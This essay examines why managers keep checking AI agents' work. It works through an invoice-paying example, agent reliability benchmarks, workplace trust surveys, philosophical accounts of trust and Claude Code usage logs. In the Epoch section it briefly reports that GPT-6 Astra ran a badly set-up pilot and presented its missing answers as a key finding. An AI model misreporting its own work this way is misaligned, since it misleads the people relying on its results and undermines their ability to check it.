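# Why managers resist letting AI work unsupervised: checking, trust and the autonomy of AI tools

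## Delegating work to AI and the ways of supervising it

Delegating work to AI means giving an AI system a task while a person remains responsible for the result. Many managers keep checking the work, even when their company bought the system to make checking unnecessary. For example, a finance manager might use an AI system to process a thousand supplier invoices a month. The system matches each invoice to its purchase order, compares the prices and quantities with what the firm ordered and received, and prepares the payment. If it makes a mistake, the firm may pay the wrong amount or pay the same bill twice, and the manager has to explain how it happened.

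### From a tool that drafts to an agent that acts

A simpler use of AI in the same office is a tool that drafts text. The manager pastes in a supplier's complaint, the tool writes a reply, and nothing happens until she sends it. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a task of several steps and takes actions itself: it logs in to the accounting system, changes a supplier's record, places a payment in the queue at the bank. Both can run on the same model. OpenAI describes its model GPT-6 Astra as able to draft summaries in a user's email and also to fill out online forms and update customer records. What makes the system a tool or an agent is what the company connects the model to, and what it lets the model do there. (Being able to act alone and having permission to do so are different things, though people call both "autonomy".)

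An error by an agent can be much harder to undo. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) sort tasks by reversibility, among other properties. A drafted email is reversible, while a sent email, a deleted database or an executed trade is not, and they want stricter safeguards for irreversible tasks. The invoice agent does both kinds of task. Matching an invoice or preparing a payment doesn't commit the firm to anything, but releasing the money usually does. Changing a supplier's bank details falls in between, since the details can be changed back before the next payment goes out.

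Delegating a whole task also differs from taking advice. If the system only matched invoices to orders and recommended payment, the manager would still make a thousand decisions a month, with each case in front of her. Once she delegates, she makes one decision, to hand the task over, and the agent settles the rest, including some questions she never learns about. For example, an invoice arrives for 100 boxes, but the warehouse recorded 98. The cause could be a short delivery, a counting error or a second parcel still on its way, and somebody has to decide how to treat it. A system that only advises would leave that decision to her, but when an agent handles the task, she sees the discrepancy only if the agent reports it or she looks for it.

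This is why Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. Delegation therefore raises the question of who answers for the outcome. The manager also has to decide when to check the AI's work, a practical problem she did not have when it only gave advice.

### Five points at which to check

Oversight covers everything people do to direct, watch, check and correct an AI system's work. Checking means examining the system's plan, actions or output for errors. Research on oversight predates AI agents. Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, which grew out of autopilots and industrial robots, describes a human supervisor who plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced software developers working with coding agents and revised Sheridan's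 scheme into seven stages, including waiting for the agent, reviewing its output and fixing things by hand. They also cite an earlier study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which distinguishes control set in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time and review afterwards.

Park's participants were developers, each supervising one coding task for about 40 minutes. A finance office handles a thousand small cases a month, so sampling belongs on its manager's list too, making five places to check.

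She can approve the agent's plan before it starts. The plan lists the invoices the agent will process, the price difference it will accept and what it will do with an invoice that has no order. Reading the plan can catch a misunderstanding that would have spoiled the whole batch, but not a misread digit on invoice 612, because the agent hasn't read that invoice yet. Park and colleagues found, in public discussions on Reddit, that concentrating on planning was one of three ways developers coped with the burden of supervision.

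Approving each action is the tightest form of supervision. The agent stops before every payment and waits for the manager to approve it. At one minute per invoice, this takes her nearly 17 hours a month, which may be a good part of the time the agent was supposed to save. She can reduce this by requiring approval only when a payment exceeds a set sum or a supplier's bank details have changed. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring, and this kind of check is event-triggered.

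A manager can also let the agent run, follow its log on the screen and interrupt when something looks odd, such as a third payment to the same supplier within ten minutes. Watching doesn't slow the agent down, but she has to be at her desk and notice the problem before the agent moves on to the next step.

A manager who inspects the result compares the agent's completed batch of payments with the invoices before it goes to the bank, and sends back any errors. This works only if the agent stops before the irreversible step of submitting the payments. A wrong amount is easier to catch than a skipped invoice, because a skipped invoice doesn't appear in the list of payments.

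Last, she can audit a sample of invoices after they have been paid. She draws 50 of the month's thousand at random and traces each one from order to bank statement. This is too late to stop any of those payments, but it helps her estimate how often the agent errs and therefore how much checking next month's batch needs. The estimate is rough, since if 20 of the thousand payments are wrong, a sample of 50 has a little under a two-in-three chance of containing even one of them.

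In practice she would combine several of these, approving the matching rules once, approving each large payment individually, and checking a sample of the rest. How much of each she needs depends first on how often the agent is wrong.

### How reliable agents are at the end of 2026

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and runs the models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model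 capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

The 27 hours are the time a human would need, which is used to measure how hard a task is. An agent usually finishes much sooner. The tasks are also tidier than most office work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are self-contained, can be graded by a program, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human in the comparison has about as much context as a new hire or a freelancer would. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the work as a whole.

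Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores.

A model can miss that standard and still get much of the work right. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in an earlier round of the same project met 65% of the items on the graders' list, but that a human colleague who handed in any of those pieces of work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so small that 22% of the runs could return no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. Someone who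 read only the final write-up could easily have believed it. However, Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because a model now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it has partly automated that step in its daily work.

METR and Epoch disagree less than the headlines suggest, because they applied different standards to different work. A model can pass half of a set of well-specified programming problems and still produce nothing that an editor would print unchanged. Performance is also uneven within OpenAI. According to internal figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the shares had been 23% and 13%, though part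 of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate. The type of task also matters a great deal. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) contrasts the 79% success rate on those checks with a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

Invoices are nearer to the easy end. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave four well-defined accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants and to Claude Opus 5. The accountants averaged about 37%. The model scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton works for Mercor, the company that built the benchmark, and the tasks were simplified versions of the benchmark's. Even taken at face value, 20 correct attempts are too few to show how often the model makes mistakes, which is what a manager most needs to know. A system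 that gets one case in a hundred wrong would get 20 in a row right about four times in five, but at a thousand invoices a month it would still send out ten wrong payments.

### What "half the time" means to the person who signs

Suppose the manager delegates a longer task, such as reconciling a year of supplier accounts, which would take a skilled person 27 hours. If METR's figure applied to accounting (METR cautions that horizons vary greatly between fields), she would have to assume, before checking the reconciliation, a 50% chance that it was wrong. How far anyone could rely on her signature would then depend entirely on how well the work had been checked.

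An agent that succeeds half the time may still succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who keeps records can use consistent failures to decide what to check next month, which she couldn't do if errors were random. If the agent always handles ordinary invoices correctly but always makes mistakes on credit notes, for example, she will see this after a few weeks of close checking and can then stop checking the ordinary invoices.

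Few people would sign off on work with even odds of success, and requiring a higher success rate sharply shortens the tasks an AI can handle. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figure of 25 minutes at 80% success. METR publishes no figure for 99%, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. As a rough extrapolation, if the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. Today's models will do better, as METR expects task lengths at high reliability to grow much as those at lower reliability have. On real work, however, the lengths may be shorter than benchmarks suggest. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a benchmark extrapolation of 26.7 hours at 80% success with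 OpenAI's internal data and finds it 133 times too long, which would leave real tasks of about 12 minutes.

A long time horizon also doesn't show that an AI tool can be left to process invoices unsupervised. METR points out that a thousand one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a longer task. Matching an invoice takes a clerk only a few minutes, and the manager's risk comes from the repetition. She needs to know the error rate per invoice on her own suppliers' paperwork, which no published benchmark includes and which she can find only by checking.

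She may also have other reasons to open the batch. She may doubt the quality of the matches, or believe that nearly all of them are right but find a single large mistaken payment too expensive to risk. She may want to make the decision herself, whatever the agent's record. She may be afraid of the technology or for her own position. She may expect the system to do harm, which is distrust in the strict sense and more than a lack of trust. And if a payment goes wrong, the finance director will question her, not the software. She may have several of these motives at once, and a colleague watching her read through the payments could not tell which.

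## How many managers hold back, and how much checking is done

Surveys show how common this reluctance is, but little about the reasons for it. Few managers would hand a core business process over to AI completely, but many already let it do smaller jobs without review, and managers are generally more willing to do so than their staff. The published figures range from 4% to 98%, largely because the survey questions differed.

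### The baseline from July 2025

*From the Edge to the Core*, by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, reports on a July 2025 survey of 603 members of *Harvard Business Review*'s audience who help decide what technology their organisations use. About two-thirds were executives, board members or senior managers, and all of their organisations had at least considered using AI agents.

Respondents picked the answer that best described their organisation's "current level of trust in agentic AI". Only 6% fully trusted agents to handle core processes from end to end. 43% trusted them with limited or routine operational tasks only, and 39% with "supervised use cases or complex, noncore processes". 8% did not trust agents for business operations, and 4% didn't know.

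The 6% figure shows only how few organisations would give an agent the whole of a core process. It doesn't show that the other 94% insist on checking. One of the report's examples of a core process is "source-to-pay", which runs from finding a supplier to paying it, and an invoice agent does only the last part. A finance manager who lets the agent pay small invoices alone, but chooses the suppliers herself, would probably pick "limited or routine operational tasks only", an answer that doesn't mention supervision. The 39% are also hard to interpret, because their answer combines supervised work with complex work outside the core.

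Respondents were also answering for their organisations. A manager who would let an agent run unsupervised may work for a company that forbids it, or the reverse. A news story in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported the result as 6% of "companies", but Harvard Business Review readers are not a representative sample of companies.

Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the report, and Lichtenberg names Amazon Web Services as a second sponsor. In a foreword, Workato's chief information officer cites the 6% as a sign of a "profound trust gap" and recommends "enterprise orchestration" to close it. Orchestration software connects a company's systems and controls what agents can do in them, so the low figure helps to sell it.

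### What people said they would accept in 2026

TeamViewer, which makes remote-access software, commissioned a larger survey in 2026. TeamViewer's *Path to the Autonomous Digital Workplace* covers 4,200 people, half of them managers and half employees without management duties. TeamViewer dates the interviews to April and May in its press release and lists nine countries. (The report itself adds Canada, which would bring the total to 4,600.)

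The headline result was that 61% would prefer AI to take no independent action. Respondents had chosen among five levels of control:

| Preferred level of control | Share |
|---|---|
| I make all decisions myself | 18% |
| AI gives insights and recommendations but doesn't act | 43% |
| AI acts once I have reviewed and approved the action | 28% |
| AI takes actions that the IT team has approved in advance | 7% |
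| AI acts in the background to fix problems before they affect me | 4% |

The 61% is the sum of the first two rows. These people want AI to take no action at all, which goes well beyond wanting to check what it does. Adding the third row, the people who want a personal veto, gives 89%. CIO Dive reported the remaining 11%, who were comfortable with actions they had not reviewed themselves.

In the same survey, however, 70% said they were comfortable with systems taking action as long as they could step in when needed. And 54% were very or completely comfortable with AI automating simple, repetitive tasks without human input, compared with 32% for handling sensitive or confidential information. People can generally prefer AI that advises to AI that acts and still be glad to let it do routine work such as filing expense receipts. The answers about specific tasks are more useful to a manager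 deciding about a particular job.

The much-quoted figure of 17% comes from Connext Global, an outsourcing company. In January 2026 it surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work, through the online platform Pollfish, according to HR Dive. In Connext's press release, reposted as SalesTechStar's *Only 17% Say Workplace AI Is Reliable Without Human Oversight*, 17% said AI could "run on its own with minimal human involvement". Another 35% said AI was reliable with light review, and a further 35% said it was reliable with dedicated oversight. The respondents were AI users of any rank, and they were asked what makes AI reliable rather than what they would permit. Only 4% said that, in their experience, AI could usually run without much attention, according to HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight*.

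Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technology professionals in 177 countries about how they use AI agents in practice, and published the results in June 2026. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% said that agents were blocked from making unapproved changes to systems. Daily use of agents at work had risen from 14% to 37% in a year. Most respondents run agents themselves, so the survey doesn't measure what their managers think, but the results show that people can take up agents quickly while still supervising them closely.

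### A fall from 75% to 56%

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks its readers whether AI agents may change production systems (the live systems that customers and staff depend on) when the changes have passed automated tests but no person has reviewed them. In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed some such changes or were building systems to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

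The 56% combines the 32% already allowing unreviewed changes in August, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% working towards it.

A drop of 19 points in a month is suspicious. VentureBeat had 140 respondents in August, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, but this sample wasn't random, because a separate group of readers and panel members chose to take part each month.

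Plumb also points out that people with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July. This change should have raised the overall figure, because in July these buyers were more permissive than other respondents, at 88%. If July's respondents had included the same share of buyers as August's, the July figure would have been roughly 77%. But the buyers' own figure fell to 61% in August. Either organisations became more cautious, or the August buyers differed from the July ones in some way that VentureBeat didn't measure.

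The earlier results also make it less likely that confidence is steadily falling. Machine Learning Times, which republished VentureBeat's June findings, gives a figure of two-thirds for that month, though possibly for a different set of respondents. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations that fully trusted automated tests of agents nearly tripled between June and July. Few companies change their minds that fast, and the samples are small, so any one month's results are weak evidence.

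Caylent, a cloud consultancy, found that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change production systems autonomously "under specific conditions" (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). The other 2% said that no level of safeguards would make this acceptable. The 98% therefore includes anyone who could think of a strict enough safeguard, and presumably many of them would never see that safeguard built.

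### How much output goes unchecked

People who want AI supervised don't necessarily check its output themselves. Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults through Pollfish in December 2025. In its *AI Oversight Gap Report*, 40% say they review AI output every time before using it and 25% most of the time. Another 17% review it only when something seems off, and 18% usually trust it as it is. The report combines the last two groups into its headline figure of 35% who "rarely or only occasionally" review AI output.

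It isn't clear who answered Resume Now's question about reviewing AI output. In the same survey, only 40% said they had ever used AI tools for work. If everyone was asked the question, most of the answers came from people who had no AI output to review. If only the users were asked, the sample was about 400.

TeamViewer's respondents used AI far more, and fewer of them checked everything. More than half (56%) said they often or always verified output before relying on it, but only 28% verified every output. On average, respondents spent two hours a week checking AI-generated work. About half said they didn't always know when to trust AI and when to verify it. Neither survey shows whether the unchecked output mattered. It may be sensible to skip checking a summary of a routine meeting, but usually not a payment file. Even people who read every output may miss mistakes.

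Managers' reports about their own teams suggest that a lot of AI runs without review. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, gives the results for five kinds of AI. For each kind, between 54% and 59% said their team's systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or could finish whole processes without human approval.

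This result differs sharply from the 6% in the Harvard Business Review survey, but the two surveys covered different things. Vanson Bourne's five kinds include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps on a screen. Companies were running such software unattended long before AI agents existed. Acting "within defined rules" is also a much lower standard than running a core process with full trust.

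Some 87% of the same decision-makers said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 45% believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable. Unchecked output therefore doesn't always mean that a manager trusts the system, as she may want more checking than is being done.

The automation company Zapier's *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (2026) reports that 45% of executives either confine human oversight to high-stakes work or have none at all. The figure groups executives who have a policy for what to check, and quite possibly a good one, with executives who leave the system unchecked.

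### Managers, executives and staff compared

Surveys that compare managers with the people they manage find that managers are less wary of AI, which is evidence against the idea that managers are especially resistant to it. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 34.8% of managers below executive level and 16.3% of staff without management duties. The sample included only 503 executives, so the two-point gap between them and other managers could easily be chance, but both groups were about twice as likely as staff without management duties to trust AI over themselves.

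Brian Elliott, a co-author of Charter's report, suggests that AI is good at executive summaries but less good at the specific problems staff have to solve. Executives also have little fear that AI will take their jobs. Still, about two-thirds of the managers and executives did not say they trusted AI more than themselves. Trusting AI's judgment is also different from letting it send a payment.

TeamViewer did ask about letting AI work alone, and managers were again more willing than employees. 60% of managers were very or completely comfortable with AI automating repetitive tasks without human input, compared with 48% of employees. For monitoring systems and issuing alerts, the figures were 53% and 43%.

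Technical expertise has a less consistent effect. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) describes people with technical skills as the most pessimistic in a survey by Riverbed, an IT company. In that survey, 90% of IT managers and technology leaders wanted to use agents for autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% said their organisation didn't want AI making operational decisions without human approval. In an earlier TeamViewer study, reported in IT Pro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*, more than six in ten executives would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, but only four in ten IT decision-makers would.

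In TeamViewer's 2026 survey, however, some 55% of IT decision-makers were mostly or completely ready for AI to act on their behalf, against 33% of decision-makers in other departments. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from their comparison groups, since the earlier one compared IT people with top executives and TeamViewer's compared them with decision-makers of all kinds outside IT. IT people could well be more cautious than the chief executive and less cautious than the head of purchasing. Their willingness in TeamViewer's survey also depended on the task: 61% were comfortable with an agent keeping systems up to date, but only 32% with it managing who has access to them.

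Some managers hardly resist AI at all. In a survey of 200 British business leaders by the software company Confluent, 70% said they second-guess themselves when AI disagrees with them, according to a news report cited in Solis's *AI Is Changing More Than Work, It's Rewiring Executive Decision-Making*. More typically, managers accept AI but become warier as it gains the power to act. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that three-quarters of 2,700 decision-makers surveyed in 28 countries for the software company SAS trusted generative AI, and 66% trusted agents.

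Sometimes the resistance comes from the company rather than the manager. Between April and June 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* reports that three-quarters said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. A manager in such a company may approve every payment herself because a rule requires it, whatever she thinks of the agent.

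### Why the answers and the behaviour can differ

People also rely on systems they say they don't fully trust. CIO Dive cites a June survey by the IT services company Kyndryl in which a quarter of business and technology leaders completely trusted their AI systems, but more than four-fifths expected autonomous agents to make decisions with material business impact within a year. The gap was wider in VentureBeat's June results, where one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, but two-thirds let agents change production systems based on it or were preparing to.

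Managers may use AI output without checking all of it, even if they don't trust it completely. Complete trust is a very high standard, and most firms depend on suppliers and employees who don't meet it. A manager can also sincerely believe that someone should read every output but not have time for it before a deadline.

People may also be reluctant to admit how they use AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,037 working US adults for the software company WalkMe, 32.5% said they had passed off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. Someone who does this has a reason to exaggerate how carefully they review the result. People may also exaggerate how much they know about AI or use it. In the same survey, 28.3% admitted to having pretended in a meeting to know about AI, and an executive may like to describe the company as further along than it is. Managers who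 answer for their teams may not know how their teams use AI. In Resume Now's survey, 15% of workers had used AI for work without telling their manager.

Sponsors can influence the impression a survey gives by choosing which question to ask and which answers to add together. Resume Now's first survey produced a headline about too much trust. Its second, in August 2026, found that 97% of workers turn to human judgment before AI (O'Bannon, 2026, *Workplace Trust in AI*). Both findings can be true, because a worker may ask a colleague first and then paste in the AI's answer unread. Half of the 2,500 knowledge workers and IT managers surveyed by the software firm GoTo said they relied on AI too heavily (Angelo, 2026). A few months later, SurveyMonkey (2026) reported that its survey with the broadcaster CNBC found "no signs of overreliance" among users.

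A manager's account of last month's work is better evidence than her general attitude, especially if she can name the actions the agent took without her approval. Usage logs are better still, since they record when people approved an action or interrupted the agent.

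## Whether checking shows a lack of trust

The finance manager who reads through the agent's payments may not trust it, but whether her checking shows this depends on what trust is. Researchers who study people at work define trust differently from researchers who study machines. A colleague who sees her checking will probably conclude that she doesn't trust the agent, and software companies draw the same conclusion about whole industries when they describe supervision as a "trust gap".

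### Trust as willingness and trust as attitude

The standard definition of trust in management research comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because you expect them to do something that matters to you. This willingness holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The finance manager is vulnerable to the agent because a wrong payment would lose her firm money and lead to an awkward meeting for her.

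The words about monitoring rule out a willingness that depends on being able to monitor, but they don't rule out monitoring itself. Suppose the manager would let the agent pay the invoices even in a month when she couldn't open the batch. She trusts it in this sense, even if she looks at the batch when she has time. If she lets the agent run only because she can look, she doesn't trust it in this sense.

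Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk on someone from actually taking it. People take the risk only if their trust in the person is greater than the risk they see in the situation. A supervisor who trusts an employee will therefore still keep an important account herself if the risk she sees in handing it over is greater than her trust. Her trust depends on how readily she trusts people in general and on her view of the employee's ability, benevolence (whether he means well by her) and integrity.

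Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on machines that select information, make decisions or control processes, such as autopilots. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" (the agent can be a person or a machine) when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, which shape intentions, which in turn shape behaviour. For example, a manager believes that a system matched 990 of last month's thousand invoices correctly, so she trusts it, intends to let it do the March batch alone, and then does so. Only the last step is reliance, which means using a system's output or letting it act. People can trust a system without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but don't have the time to switch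 it on.

A person can trust a system under one of the two definitions but not the other. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, describe someone who says he trusts his home security system to detect intruders, then goes away for a month and asks a friend to check the house. He has the attitude that Lee and See call trust but, at least for that month, may lack the willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the definitions by proposing that a person weighs the attitude and the perceived risk, and that the willingness is the result. They add that questions such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" capture the attitude. A survey that asks managers this question therefore doesn't measure what they would let the system do.

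Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See call it calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be too coarse. If the invoice agent is excellent with ordinary invoices and poor with credit notes, a manager who trusts it moderately with both trusts it too little with the invoices and too much with the credit notes, even though her overall impression is about right.

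A manager whose trust in an agent is well calibrated may still have reason to check its work. If she knows that it gets one invoice in a hundred wrong, her trust is accurate, but she still has wrong payments to find. Wisniewski and colleagues make a related objection to judging trust only against a system's capabilities. A driver may know exactly how unreliable his old navigation system is and still follow it down a clogged side road, because he has too little confidence in his own sense of the traffic. To decide well, he has to compare how the journey would go with and without the system. The manager likewise has to compare the results with and without the agent, taking her own error rate into account.

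### Whether anyone can trust a tool

An older doubt is whether "trust" is the right word for software. Mayer and colleagues restrict their definition to another party whom the trusting person perceives as acting "with volition", or by its own will. In their example, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the weather but doesn't trust it, because the weather has no will. Since the definition depends on what the trusting person perceives, a manager who thinks of the invoice agent as a literal-minded colleague could trust it, while another who thinks of the same product as a complicated spreadsheet could not.

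The philosopher Annette Baier drew a firmer line between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She argued that trusting someone means relying on their good will towards you, which is why they can betray you, whereas someone you merely rely on can only disappoint you. Immanuel Kant took his daily walk so punctually that, as the story goes, his neighbours set their clocks by him. If he had slept in one day, they would have had the wrong time, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on his concern for them. An invoice agent may be even more regular than Kant, but unless it has something like good will towards the manager, she can only rely on it.

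Later philosophers have loosened the condition or dropped it. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), Richard Holton argued that the difference lies in the attitude of the person who trusts, who relies on someone and is ready to feel betrayed if they fail. A manager who finds that the agent has paid the same bill twice may be furious, but people also get furious with ordinary machines, and on Holton's view what counts is whether she feels betrayed. C. Thi Nguyen went further in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), arguing that to trust something is to stop questioning it, and that people can trust objects in this way. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't keep wondering halfway up the cliff whether it will hold, so she can concentrate on the rock.

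If Baier is right, the manager who checks doesn't trust the agent, but neither does a manager who never looks at the payments, and nobody who uses a calculator trusts it either. Her lack of trust therefore doesn't set her apart from them. If Nguyen is right, checking is close to the opposite of trust, because to check something is to question it. His account is the best support for the colleague's inference.

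On Baier's view, the manager can still trust the people behind the agent, because they can betray her. They include the colleague who set up the matching rules and the vendor who promised that the agent would never change bank details by itself. When the agent fails, part of what looks like lost trust in the software may be lost trust in them.

For everyday purposes, it's enough to define trust as willingness to depend on someone or something that could let you down. This definition covers software without anyone having to decide whether software has a will.

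### From checking to distrust, premise by premise

Set out in full, the colleague's argument is short:

1. To trust someone with a task is to forgo monitoring them.
2. This manager monitors the agent.
3. So this manager does not trust the agent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The claim that trusting means not monitoring has some support in the research. Mayer and colleagues write that trust must replace supervision in teams that manage themselves, because nobody can directly observe the work. Lee and See make the same point about trust in general. Mayer and colleagues also advise researchers to treat monitoring someone as a sign of not taking a risk on them.

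But not taking a risk is different from not trusting. In their own model, a person declines a risk whenever the risk (R) is greater than their trust (T). An onlooker who sees a manager checking can infer only that R is greater than T. The manager's trust may be low, or it may be high but outweighed by an even higher risk.

The premise also has two meanings, and the argument needs both at once. It could mean that a person who trusts does not monitor. Then the colleague has all the evidence he needs, but the premise is doubtful, since people look over the work of colleagues they trust all the time. Or it could mean that a person who trusts *would be prepared* to go without monitoring. That is much more plausible, and it's close to what Mayer and colleagues wrote. But then the colleague would have to know what the manager would do if she couldn't check, and he can't learn that by watching her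 check.

It may even be wrong to say that she monitors the agent. When she compares the bank details on a payment with those in the supplier's file, she may be looking for a fraudulent supplier. A forged invoice can match a purchase order perfectly, so she may want to stop a payment even when the agent has done its job. She may also be looking for her own mistakes, such as a price tolerance she set too generously in January.

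### Three cases

Many firms require two signatures on every payment above a certain sum. The rule applies to new clerks and to a head of accounts with twenty years' service, and hardly anyone takes offence at it. It also protects honest staff, because the second signature is evidence in their favour when money goes missing. Since the rule treats everyone alike, an onlooker can't infer from it what a manager thinks of a particular clerk, as they could if she asked for a second signature from that clerk only. A defender of the argument could reply, with some justification, that the firm as an institution trusts nobody, and that the rule exists because any employee might be dishonest. But that still wouldn't show what the manager herself thinks of the clerk. Likewise, if a company-wide rule requires her to approve an AI agent's payments, her approvals don't show what she thinks of the agent.

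Now suppose that the agent has paid small invoices for a year with hardly a mistake, and today it has prepared a payment of two million dollars. The manager checks every digit. Her opinion of the agent needn't have changed since yesterday. T has stayed where it was, and R has risen past it. (How large a payment must be to justify a check depends on the error rate, the possible loss and the cost of looking.)

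Mayer and colleagues say the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until someone adds what for. A manager who checks only an agent's large payments might therefore trust it with small payments but not with large ones. This makes sense if large payments are a different kind of work, perhaps because they involve foreign currencies or contracts paid in stages, and the agent has no record with those. If the payments differ only in amount, the agent is as likely to be right about the large ones, and it would be odd to say that she has lost trust in it. If she would read a large payment just as closely when her best clerk had prepared it, she is checking because of the payment rather than because she doubts the agent.

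In the last case, a manager thinks the agent is bad at its job but has no time to check its work. It's the last day of the quarter and 400 invoices are waiting, so she lets them go through unchecked. She relies on the agent without trusting it. She is not a counterexample to the argument, which is only that people who trust don't monitor, not that everyone who doesn't monitor trusts. But her case does refute the reverse inference, that a manager who leaves the system alone must be confident in it. That inference is at least as common and probably more dangerous. A software company that measures trust by the share of actions customers let through would wrongly count her as trusting the agent.

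Despite these cases, checking is still some evidence of low trust. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. All had used AI, but they were members of the public, not managers in particular. Each person judged nine tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, personal finance or work. The more a person trusted the agent with a task, the more of it they wanted to automate. So, other things being equal, someone who keeps close control of a task probably trusts the agent less. In their written answers, however, participants often wanted the AI to do a large part of the work while they kept oversight or the final decision, so people can evidently trust an agent quite a lot and still want this control.

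The colleague's inference is therefore strongest when little else could explain the check, such as when the payment is small, no rule requires anyone to look at it, and the manager wouldn't check it if a clerk had prepared it. Even then, she may like to decide for herself, or she may know that the finance director will ask her about it.

### What experienced users of a coding agent do

If trust replaced checking, people should check a system less as they use it and find that it works. Usage logs can test this better than surveys can, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions between people and agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch on automatic approval.

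Experienced users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval more often than newer users did, which fits the idea that trust replaces checking, but they also interrupted it more often. About 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work from when Claude starts to when it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude on about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

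Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A beginner approves each action before it happens and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In the invoice office, the manager would stop approving payments one by one and follow the log on her screen instead. If Anthropic is right, people who presumably trust the agent more still check it, but at a different point in the work.

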